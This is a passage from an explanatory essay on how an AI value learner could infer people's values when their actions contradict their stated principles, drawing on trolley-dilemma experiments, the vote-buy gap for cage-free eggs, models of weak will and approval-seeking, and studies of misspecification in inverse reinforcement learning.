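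In the written version, 34 per cent declined to press the button, and 16 per cent did in the real one. The students had also rated ten imaginary trolley-style dilemmas. Those more willing to sacrifice one to save many were more likely to redirect the imaginary shock, but the ratings did not significantly predict what students did with real mice. They did predict how quickly students pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. So a person's principles can affect how she experiences a choice even when they don't predict what she chooses, and a learner that records only the choice would miss this effect.

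Several psychologists disputed these conclusions, and Bostyn and Roets replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. The published odds ratios support their objection. A one-point increase in willingness to sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing the imaginary button by 2.14 and the real one by 1.35, but the difference between these effects is smaller than its standard error. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point and said their study had too few participants to test the difference properly. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that people choose differently when the mice are real, but much weaker evidence that their stated principles lose their predictive power.

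Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings of sacrificing one and of refusing to, and found a borderline relation with the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that the two ratings measure different things. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019), noted that they had made such comparisons earlier. In some of their experiments, people decided which children would lose charity meals. Bostyn and Roets acknowledge that some of the results differ from their own, and suggest that taking away a benefit may differ from inflicting pain.

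Colman and colleagues also worried that deception makes participants suspicious. The students in the mouse study were on average 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, which seems high for an experiment that relied on them expecting one. But only 12 were completely certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

Białek and colleagues (2019) defended imaginary dilemmas on different grounds, arguing that few people ever face such decisions but many judge those who do. The difference between judging a choice and making one matters for a value learner, because someone's opinion of abortion law is partly a judgement about other people's conduct. A person's answer to an imaginary case could be good evidence of how they would judge others but poor evidence of what they would do.

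### Newer experiments with real consequences

Bostyn and a larger team later replicated the mouse study, replacing the mice with human volunteers and using real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict real choices. The paper calls the relation moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest".

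Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, so that the same volunteers did not suffer both times. Their principle depended on what had already happened, so a learner that assumed a fixed score for each outcome would treat many of these switches as noise. Other participants thought pain is easier to bear in company, or did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Cowan and colleagues heard similarly specific reasons from opponents of abortion who would help a friend get one.

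Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether imaginary choices predict real ones. He recruited 301 people who had answered trolley problems online four or five years earlier. They now decided whether a trolley would destroy the $1 bonuses of participants on one track or another. People who had always chosen to save the larger number in the imaginary cases were 13 percentage points more likely to do so consistently with the bonuses. Past failures to prevent a larger loss also predicted later ones, but past choices to cause an equal or larger loss did not clearly predict later ones.

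The decision-maker could never lose their own dollar, so this experiment did not test whether people keep their principles when they have something to lose. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments as mixed. Together, the newer studies make it hard to justify ignoring what people say about imaginary cases, but they give no reason to assume that people will do as they say.

### Voting against eggs and buying them

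Outside the laboratory, people sometimes vote to ban products they continue to buy, a mismatch economists call the vote-buy gap. In 2008, 63 per cent of Californian voters supported a ban on small cages for laying hens. According to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, 90 to 95 per cent of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages. NC State Economist (2022) uses retail scanner data to put the cage-free share of Californian egg consumption at 14 per cent.

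Group averages can create false contradictions, as they can with abortion and religion, but here the numbers are large enough to rule that out. If 90 per cent of voters bought eggs from caged hens, at least 53 per cent must have both bought them and voted for the ban (0.63 + 0.90 − 1). This figure is only a guide, because the share of eggs sold that came from caged hens isn't exactly the share of voters who bought them. The votes also didn't come mainly from people who never buy eggs, since WATTAgNet, a trade publication, reports that 94 per cent of American households buy them.

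*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the vote-buy gap in a laboratory with real food and money. Participants first chose between snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban those snacks. An earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reports that people who had chosen the snacks made with caged-hen eggs also voted to ban those snacks. The researchers varied the conditions to test several explanations. The thesis found no strong support for any of them, but the published paper found some support for two, including that shoppers mistakenly believe they are already buying cage-free eggs.

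If shoppers are mistaken in this way, the purchase is an error and the vote is the better guide to their values. An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, also suggests that people may misunderstand what "cage-free" means. But shoppers who understand the labels can have a consistent reason to vote one way and buy another, because a purchase affects only the eggs they buy, while a successful vote changes how everyone's eggs are produced.

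A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Californians eat about 300 eggs each per year, or 25 dozen, which is roughly what one hen lays. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen, so switching would cost one person about $25 a year. Let v be the amount she would pay to keep one hen out of a cage for a year, c the $25 cost, and N the roughly 40 million hens that supply the state. If the extra cost is the same under a ban, she should:

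$$\text{buy cage-free eggs if } v > c, \qquad \text{vote for the ban if } Nv > c$$

If keeping one hen out of a cage is worth $1 a year to a shopper, she should buy the cheaper eggs from caged hens and vote for a ban on cages. So should anyone who values it at between about a ten-thousandth of a cent and $25. The chance that her vote decides the result doesn't matter, because it reduces the expected costs and benefits of voting by the same proportion. A learner would be wrong to infer from her purchase that she didn't care about hens, or from her vote that she cared a great deal.

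Some people who vote for the ban but buy the cheaper eggs may still be hypocrites. One vote almost never decides a state referendum, so someone who doesn't care about hens can vote for the ban and feel virtuous at almost no expected cost. Secret ballots make the vote less useful for impressing other people, though voters can still tell their friends how they voted. But voting for the ban and buying the cheaper eggs is only weak evidence of hypocrisy, because people who care a little about hens would do the same as people who only want to seem caring.

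Experimenters could separate people who want a rule that binds everyone from those who vote for show by making each vote more likely to decide the result. Support should hold up in the first group and fall in the second. Researchers could also ask how much money people would accept to give up the ban. Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, describes a survey in California, Massachusetts and Nevada that asked residents how much they would need to save on eggs before they would vote to repeal their state's ban. The answers are hypothetical, but researchers can compare them with what people pay in shops.

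Weak will may also explain why a shopper votes to ban eggs from caged hens but still buys them. She may intend to buy cage-free eggs but give in when she sees the prices, and vote for the ban to remove the temptation. In that case, she should also accept a binding arrangement that applies only to her, such as a grocery account that blocks her from buying eggs from caged hens. A shopper who wants everyone to switch together should refuse that arrangement, because she would pay more and help only one hen.

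The table compares how well each design separates these explanations.

| Design | What it helps to tell apart | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip that people can fudge (Batson) | Hypocrisy from fairness openly outweighed by self-interest, since only a hypocrite needs to flip | Whether people who ignored the coin were hypocritical or weak-willed |
| Choice of a coin that people can or cannot fudge (*Moral hypocrisy*) | Hypocrisy from weak will, since a weak-willed person should welcome a coin she can't fudge | Whether people misreport their values when nothing is at stake |
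| Money or another person's pain (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | An outweighed value from misreporting and from weakness in the face of real cash, using the realistic imaginary version | How far the written answers differed because of their format |
| Shocks to mice or people, with nothing to gain (Bostyn and colleagues) | Conflicts between moral values from self-interested hypocrisy | Whether imaginary answers are misreports or honest mistakes |
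| Shopping followed by a vote (Paul and colleagues) | A real gap within one person from a false contradiction between group averages | Whether weak will, hypocrisy or an outweighed value caused it |

### What carries over to abortion and guns

Someone might own a handgun and support a law against handguns because the law would disarm other people too. If she gave up her gun alone, she would lose its protection while burglars kept their guns, but she might feel safe without it if a law disarmed everyone. A town could test this explanation with a buy-back that takes effect only if most owners sign up. An owner who signs up probably wanted a rule for everyone, while one who refuses either values the gun more than the principle or never held the principle. The explanation covers only support for the law. If an owner also believes that she personally should not keep a handgun, owning one still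 conflicts with that belief, although other people's guns may give her a reason to keep it that outweighs the belief.

The explanation fits abortion less well. Someone who votes for a ban because she believes abortion kills a child cannot regard her own abortion as a tiny contribution to a problem that only collective action can solve. She believes a child's life depends on her decision, whatever other women do. Weak will might explain her vote better, if she wants the law to stop her from doing something she expects to regret. Her vote could also express a judgement about other women that she does not apply to herself.

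A learner should apply the same reasoning to gaps in the opposite political direction. A landlady may vote against every gun restriction but forbid guns in her building, and a father may vote to keep abortion legal but urge his daughter to continue a pregnancy. Like the Turnaway patients who called abortion wrong but wanted it legal, both may distinguish what the law should allow from what they want in their own building or family.

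The laboratory choices were also much quicker than the decisions they stand in for. The students had 20 seconds to decide about the mice, far less time than it takes to arrange an abortion or buy a handgun. Sudden impulse is therefore less likely to explain Dana's act than a student's. Long-lasting pressure is more likely to explain Dana's, and none of these experiments imposed any.

FeldmanHall's results suggest that a learner could ask about values by describing specific situations in detail. It could ask Dana what she would do if she became pregnant in a month when she was short of money and already had children to support, rather than whether abortion is wrong. Her answer would probably predict her conduct better, but it might not be a better guide to her values. A vivid description may remind her of things that matter to her, but it may also put her under the same pressure that would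 later distort her choice.

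## Models of weak will, hypocrisy and socially desirable answers

To choose between explanations of Dana's act and her statement, a learner needs to know how probable the act and statement would be under each explanation. It can calculate these probabilities for weak will, hypocrisy and the wish for approval only after someone has turned them into models. The learner can then compare the models by Bayes' rule, as the observer compared two reward functions for the commuter.

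### What random slips can explain

Suppose Dana's principle makes an abortion worth one point less to her than continuing the pregnancy, and β, the rationality parameter, is 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance that she has the abortion is e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.27, so a single lapse would not be surprising. The chance that she has one in each of three successive pregnancies is 0.27³, or about 0.02. If an abortion were instead worth one point more to her, the chance of three would be 0.39, about twenty times as high. An observer who initially thought the two reward functions equally likely would be 73 per cent confident of the second after one abortion and 95 per cent after three.

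Repetition therefore shows when a noise explanation is mistaken, but few women will ever repeat the act. With a single act, the learner has to consider how strong the principle was. If it was worth five points, the chance of a slip is below 1 per cent. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that chance to 38 per cent, but the learner must then expect Dana to be just as erratic whenever five points are at stake. Her record of paying the rent and collecting her children from school would probably contradict this.

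Dana's neighbour provides more evidence because she could sell her handgun at any time. The learner should count only the occasions when she had to think about the gun, such as renewing a permit or moving house, because she doesn't make a new decision about it every month. If the learner counted each month as a separate choice with a 0.27 chance of a slip, it would wrongly put the chance of her keeping the gun for a year by accident at less than one in a million.

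### A model of temptation

Weak will biases a person's choices in the same direction each time, so averaging over many choices does not remove it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that allowed only for random errors might predict the smoker's behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values. They address this by building a specific weakness, hyperbolic discounting, into the model of how a person plans.

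Discounting means giving future rewards less weight than present ones. In the hyperbolic form, a reward d days away has the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. To a person with k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If she chooses a month ahead, $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

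Such reversals never happen under exponential discounting, in which every extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor. No other form of discounting rules them out, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Evans and colleagues combine the hyperbolic weight with the Boltzmann rule. The person still chooses better options exponentially more often, but the expected value of action a in situation s, seen from d steps away, is now

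$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',\,d+1}[a']\big]$$

The first term is the immediate payoff U(s, a), reduced for delay. The second is the average value of what follows, which depends on the next situation s′ and the action a′ she expects to take there. A naive person expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated person knows that a temptation will feel stronger when she is close to it, and plans for that.

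Skalse and Abate give an example with k = 1, in which a person considers joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. At the outset, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, while staying at home is worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A third type, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function, so a learner that mistakes one type for another will misjudge how much the person values her health.

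### The cafe and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch on a small grid of streets, with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path towards the cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

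The learner infers the causes of such a walk by calculating how probable it would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise. If Alice knew which places were open, her walk implies either that she is very erratic or that she is naive and prefers the cafe, but weakly enough that a nearby doughnut could tempt her.

In a further test, the same person went to the doughnut shop twice and once took Beth's longer route to the cafe. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. The full learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and this rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise. The detour is evidence of a preference for the cafe because someone who preferred doughnuts would have had little reason to walk further to avoid them.

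Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe. The researchers describe this as a majority agreeing with the learner, but they give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may be evenly divided. For 50 yes-or-no answers, the usual 95 per cent margin would be closer to 14 points. The answers still show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

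In two other experiments, people explained the walks. In one, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the other, 71 people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than a simple preference for the place where the walker ended up or false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer branch was open.

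People therefore inferred weakness mainly when they already had evidence of a preference that the walker hadn't followed. Dana's statement is the main evidence of this kind in her case, but the learner must also decide whether to trust it. Evans and colleagues also say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. That need is greater for abortion, because people who agree in their judgements about someone eating doughnuts may disagree about Dana.

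### Whether temptation describes an abortion decision

A doughnut gives pleasure immediately and does its harm later. An abortion is closer to the reverse, since the bill, the procedure and any distress at breaking a principle come first, while the relief of not raising another child is spread over years. Someone who discounts hyperbolically should therefore tend to postpone the appointment. But some relief is immediate, such as relief from nausea or from the fear that somebody will notice the pregnancy, so the model could still fit some women.

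The need to plan is another difficulty for the model. Where the law imposes a waiting period of up to 72 hours, a woman must decide at least that far in advance and then decide again on the day. If she were strongly tempted only when the act was imminent, she would not make the appointment, or she would often cancel it. The model fits better if the pressure lasts for weeks, but such pressure resembles a change in her circumstances more than a moment of weakness.

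The model does offer an explanation of Dana's earlier statement. Her principle might outweigh everything else when a pregnancy is years away, but not when she is pregnant. Her view could also change because she has learned what it is like to be pregnant and short of money. Only the first explanation predicts that she will return to her earlier judgement and regret giving in once the temptation has passed. Nearly all the women in the Turnaway Study stood by their abortions, which suggests that this pattern is uncommon.

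Constraint explains some cases better. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner may wrongly believe that someone could have taken a certain action, and might then infer that she strongly valued not taking it. For example, if a violent partner had left Dana no safe way to continue the pregnancy, a learner that believed she could have continued it might infer that she strongly valued ending it.

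A shortage of money usually lies between these cases. It makes continuing a pregnancy harder but not impossible, so it is often better to say that a woman's principle was outweighed than that she gave in to temptation. The distinction affects what an assistant should do. A woman who was tempted may want help limiting her own later choices, while one whose principle was outweighed may want money or childcare and resent any such limits.

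### A model of statements

The models so far take Dana's statement as given. A designer can also model the statement as a choice, in which she weighs saying what she believes against the approval she expects. Suppose she can say only that abortion is "wrong" or "acceptable". With β = 1, a simple version of such a model is

$$P(\text{she says "wrong"}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(h\,b + w\,g)\big)}$$

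Here b is 1 if she believes abortion is wrong and −1 if she doesn't, h is how much she cares about stating her belief accurately, and w is how much she cares about approval. The variable g is the approval she expects to gain from this audience by saying "wrong" instead of "acceptable", and it is negative if she expects to lose approval.

The table uses invented values of h = 2 and w = 1. Its last column shows how confident an initially undecided learner would be, after she says abortion is wrong, that she believes it.

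| Audience | g | Says "wrong" if she believes it | Says "wrong" if she doesn't | Learner's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her congregation | 3 | 99% | 73% | 58% |
| An anonymous form | 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Colleagues who favour abortion rights | −3 | 27% | 0.7% | 98% |

A statement is weak evidence of the speaker's belief if it pleases the audience and strong evidence if it displeases them. For example, when a woman tells pro-choice colleagues that abortion is acceptable, her statement is weak evidence that she believes it, but it would be strong evidence if her colleagues opposed abortion. The learner has to estimate g separately for each community because even its direction can differ.

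If the learner hears Dana only in church, it can explain her words by a sincere belief or by a large w. Hearing her speak to different audiences helps tell these apart, because g changes while her belief presumably stays the same. However, the learner still cannot tell whether h is positive. Someone who held the opposite belief and preferred to misstate it would have the same product hb and would say the same things to every audience. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, so the learner has to assume that people would rather tell the truth when nothing else is at stake.

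This model represents both social desirability bias and hypocrisy as a wish for approval. To tell them apart, a learner needs evidence of what the speaker does when following her standard requires a sacrifice. The speaker may also want her own approval. If saying "abortion is wrong" helps Dana think well of herself, g stays above zero even on an anonymous form or in her diary, so a learner cannot assume that what she says in private is what she believes.

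### Wanting to look moral as a value

Dana may care about her place in her congregation for its own sake, and many people would count belonging and a good name among the things they value. If the designer treats w as a source of error and removes it once the learner has estimated b, the learner may lose part of what she values. The formula describes her words equally well whether the designer places the wish for approval in her reward function or treats it as a distortion in her planner.

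Whether an assistant treats a person's wish for approval as a bias or a value affects what it does. Suppose Dana has had an abortion and privately thinks abortion is acceptable, but says otherwise in church. An assistant that discarded her wish for approval as a bias might mention her abortion in a message to a friend from the congregation. An assistant that counted the wish as a value would keep the abortion private. Neither should conclude that she wants help to avoid abortions, because she wants people to think she opposes abortion but doesn't oppose it herself.

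Even if a learner counts approval as a value, it still has to decide how much weight approval deserves. The neighbour might want help hiding her handgun from colleagues, and an assistant could reasonably keep her secret but refuse to write false statements for her. Dana might also wish that she cared less about what people think. If so, the learner has found a conflict between two of her values and needs her considered view of it before it can help.

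### Lies about facts and lies about values

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests another way to estimate how much people misrepresent their values. He starts by observing that people often notice when someone claims a value he plainly lacks, because he hesitates or grimaces. Yet it is odd that false claims about values produce the usual signs of lying if nobody can check a person's values even in principle.

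Armstrong answers that people carry a model of their own values, so those values feel to them like facts. Lying about values would then trigger the same responses as lying about facts. A designer could train a system to detect lies about facts, which researchers can check, and then apply it to a large collection of moral statements. The method depends on the normative assumption that lying about facts resembles lying about values. If this holds, the system could help estimate whether Dana is being fully honest when she speaks to her congregation.

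One reader objected that most people who claim values they don't seem to have sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals, and don't notice when they act otherwise. A lie detector would pass their statements as honest. Another reader observed that "I value animals" conveys little, while "I value animals more than economic growth" is more informative. Dana's learner has the same problem, since verifying that she sincerely opposes abortion would not show how she weighs that principle against her children's welfare.

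Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, provide a partial test of Armstrong's assumption. They trained the language model FLAN-T5 on truthful and false texts of three kinds: 2,500 opinions on five topics such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of personal memories, and 1,640 descriptions of future plans. In one design, they trained the model on two kinds of text and tested it on the third. This is close to the test Armstrong's assumption needs, because memories and plans are largely matters of fact, while opinions are closer to values.

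Loconte and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy for the designs in which the model had already trained on the kind of text it was judging, but not for transfer to an unfamiliar kind. In their analysis of the wording, truthful descriptions of plans used more concrete words than false ones, while for opinions the false texts were more concrete. A system that learned from people's plans to treat concrete language as a sign of honesty would therefore treat a sign of dishonesty as a sign of honesty when judging their opinions.

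The texts also differ from the shading Armstrong has in mind. Participants wrote false opinions because researchers asked them to, not to win anyone's approval. The researchers had to take each person's word for which opinion they really held. The study can therefore test whether people write differently when they contradict what they say they believe, but it can't reveal beliefs they conceal from researchers or from themselves.

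Programs that classify statements as true or false also have limited accuracy, even within one kind of statement. Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, in *Lying Words*, analysed five samples of true and false stories about events or attitudes. Their program was right 67 per cent of the time under the more favourable conditions and, according to Robb's summary of the paper (2016), 61 per cent overall. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (2018), Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues correctly classified more than 80 per cent of statements about weekend plans, but only 63 per cent in an independent sample.

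Such accuracy would be of little use to a learner trained on mostly sincere statements. Suppose 10 in every 100 people misstate their view on abortion, and a detector is right 63 per cent of the time about both honest and dishonest statements. It will flag about six of the ten and about 33 of the 90 who were honest, so roughly five in six of the people it flags were honest. A designer would also need to measure the error rates separately for each side of the debate, because a detector that was better at spotting false pro-life statements than false pro-choice ones would make the pro-life side look less sincere.

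### Comparing the readings of Dana

The learner can now compare three readings of Dana. On the error reading, she opposes abortion and acted from weak will. On the audience reading, she doesn't oppose it but says she does to win approval. On the outweighed-value reading, she opposes it, but something else mattered more. Suppose the learner starts by giving each reading a probability of one-third and then makes two observations. Dana repeats on an anonymous form that she opposes abortion, and she says she would make the same choice again in the same circumstances. The likelihoods below are invented.

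| | Error | Audience | Outweighed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she repeats her view anonymously | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance that she says she would choose the same again | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Result if each reading starts at 1/3 | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| Result if the readings start at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 59% | 7% | 33% |

A woman who spoke only to please her congregation has little reason to repeat herself anonymously, and one who regards her abortion as a failure of will is unlikely to say she would do it again. Both answers are likely if she holds the value she stated but other values outweighed it, so observing both makes this reading much more probable than the others if all started out equally probable.

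The last row shows how much the conclusion depends on the designer's initial beliefs. A designer who began 80 per cent confident that people who break their principles are weak-willed would still favour that reading after the same two answers. Her confidence has fallen, and more evidence of the same kind would eventually change her mind, but the assistant may have to act before Dana provides enough of it.

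The results also depend on the likelihoods. Woodruff and colleagues suggested that people come to favour whatever outcome they get, so a woman who acted from weakness might later persuade herself that she was right. If the chance that such a woman would choose the same again is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the results from equal starting points become 35, 12 and 53 per cent. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two answers are independent within each reading. If Dana wanted to appear consistent on both forms, the learner would be counting some of the evidence twice.

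The three readings also leave out constraint. A woman whose partner left her no safe alternative could repeat her principle anonymously and say that she would have to do the same again. If the learner gave constraint the same likelihoods as an outweighed value, and all four readings the same starting probability, constraint and an outweighed value would each end at 41 per cent. The learner would have to establish what Dana was able to do before inferring what she preferred.

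### Observations that would separate the readings

To test the audience reading, the learner needs to know what Dana does for her principle when nobody will find out. An anonymous donation to a charity that supports women who continue their pregnancies would be strong evidence against that reading. It would do little to distinguish error from an outweighed value, because a woman who sincerely opposes abortion might donate in either case. A change in her stated view after she left the congregation would favour the audience reading, although she might have left because her beliefs had already changed.

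To separate error from an outweighed value, the designer needs to observe a choice the woman makes about her own future choices. Beth took the longer route because she expected temptation, and if the woman thinks her will failed, she might similarly ask her sister to hold her to her principle. If an outweighed value explains the abortion, she should welcome help that eases the conflict but refuse an arrangement that binds her whatever happens. Suppose she refuses such an arrangement, and the probability of refusal is 0.3 on the error reading and 0.9 on each of the other two. For the designer who started at 80 per cent, the probability of error then falls from 59 to 33 per cent, and the remaining reading rises from 7 to 12 per cent. The outweighed-value reading rises from 33 to 55 per cent and becomes the most probable.

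If she continued a later pregnancy when she had more money, and would otherwise have preferred an abortion, that would be evidence against the audience reading. It would not show whether her will failed the first time or her principle was outweighed, but her own account could. We would expect her to say that the first decision was wrong if her will failed, and that both decisions were right in their circumstances if her principle was outweighed.

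The same method applies to the neighbour, whose error would have been to buy the handgun in a fright. Suppose she repeats her view anonymously and still has the gun a year later. Keeping a gun takes no effort, so a frightened buyer might have a 0.5 chance of keeping it. With equal prior probabilities and the other likelihoods the same as Dana's, the probabilities become 31 per cent for error, 13 per cent for audience and 56 per cent for an outweighed value.

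A new decision would be more informative. If somebody stole the gun and she calmly bought another, the probability of that purchase on the error reading might be 0.2, and replacing the 0.5 with this figure would give the same results as for Dana. The designer can assign different likelihoods to the two women's actions because keeping a gun is easier than repeating an abortion, but not because of the political side their principles belong to.

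### When the model of the person is wrong

A learner that uses Bayes' rule can compare only the explanations its designer included. Steinhardt and Evans describe three things besides values that a learner can get wrong: the actions open to a person, the information she has, and her long-term plans. Somebody who walks to a cafe, not knowing it has closed, may seem to want the walk itself. Somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on the 100th may seem to enjoy the task, and a learner that made this mistake would still predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

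They demonstrate the danger with a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes she is rational apart from random slips, and after six days it infers with very high confidence that she hardly cares about the work. When she finishes it, the learner attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never infers with confidence that she doesn't care.

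This model may fit the man who says that every responsible adult should keep a gun but has never bought one. He would have to deal with the expense and paperwork before getting any protection, so he may put off the purchase every month while meaning what he says. A learner that doesn't allow for this possibility would treat each month's delay as further evidence that he doesn't believe his principle. Steinhardt and Evans's example also shows why it helps to follow one person for a long time. Most available data consist of brief records of many people, which makes it hard to tell a delay from a lack of interest.

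The problem would remain even if models predicted behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but they argue that an assistant should not promote his habit. They mention proposals to rely on what people choose after sufficient reflection, but say that how to turn these into a safe and practical method is an open problem.

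*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) later analysed how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become faulty. That analysis could not distinguish small errors from large ones, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured their size. An error in β is still harmless, but if the learner has the discount rate even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the two are almost unrelated. An arbitrarily small mistake about how actions lead to outcomes can cause an equally large error.

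A small error in the discount rate can change how a reward function is expected to affect behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives someone 900 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 points one step later. If she multiplies each later step by 0.9, the two amounts cancel and don't affect her behaviour. If the true factor is 0.91, the later loss counts as 910 points, so she loses 10 points overall by entering. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the factor would make the same difference. Observing behaviour cannot rule out such hidden pairs, and a learner that uses the wrong factor will misjudge which ones cancel.

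Knowing exactly how a person discounts is not enough either. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in someone who discounts hyperbolically but lead to different actions in someone who discounts exponentially. Even unlimited observations of a tempted person would not show what she would do if she were consistent over time. Evans and colleagues avoided this difficulty by considering a few restaurants and a limited range of possible tastes. A designer could restrict the possible values in Dana's case too, but this would help only if her real values were among those allowed.

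Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred values, but their proof uses a person whose biases affect exactly the actions the learner observes. They then add a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of her behaviour, so improving the model lowers the limit on that expected error.

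Their experiments support this for several biases. In grid simulations, short-sighted people stopped at a small nearby reward instead of heading for a distant goal, and the learner's error in inferring the goal's value grew gradually as their behaviour departed from its model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed short of the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where they had been trying to land improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

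The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate study the worst case, while Hong and colleagues study more favourable conditions. Skalse and Abate object that the optimistic result assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely available, and that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank a person's options in opposite orders. In the landing game, the researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could measure how much the error shrank. A designer who changes the likelihoods for Dana can see how much the conclusion changes, but has no independent record of her values to check whether the new conclusion is more accurate.

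## Tests on recommender systems and AI agents

Companies that recommend films, videos and posts have long records of what users did but none of what they value. They can ask users which items they wanted to see, and researchers have used such answers to compare systems that learn from behaviour with systems that learn from statements.

### Choosing a film in a hurry

A recommender system predicts which items a person will choose and puts them at the top of her list. Most of these systems learn from clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour, on the assumption that people choose what they want. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this assumption is least safe when people choose quickly. Someone in a hurry falls back on stereotypes and gut responses, and she may react to a detail, such as a name, that she never decided to consider. In their model,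 the chance that she chooses an item is

$$P(\text{choose}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-u\,(1 - b\,g)\big)}$$

Here u is how much she values the item, g is 1 if someone outside her social group recommends it and 0 otherwise, and b is her bias, which is larger when she is rushed. Suppose a film is worth 1 to her. If a member of her own group recommends it, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If an outsider recommends it and haste raises b to 0.5, she chooses it 62 per cent of the time. She would also choose a film worth 0.5 to her 62 per cent of the time if her own group recommended it, so her choices alone do not show whether she was biased or liked the film less.

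To test the idea, the researchers asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a person whose name suggested a race and gender, and the researchers paired names with films at random. They told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points among unhurried participants and 3.1 points among rushed ones.

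The difference of 1.7 points could be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly 2 points, judging from the significance levels. A second experiment with 753 white men didn't reproduce it. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points when they had time and 0.5 when they were rushed, and neither figure was statistically significant.

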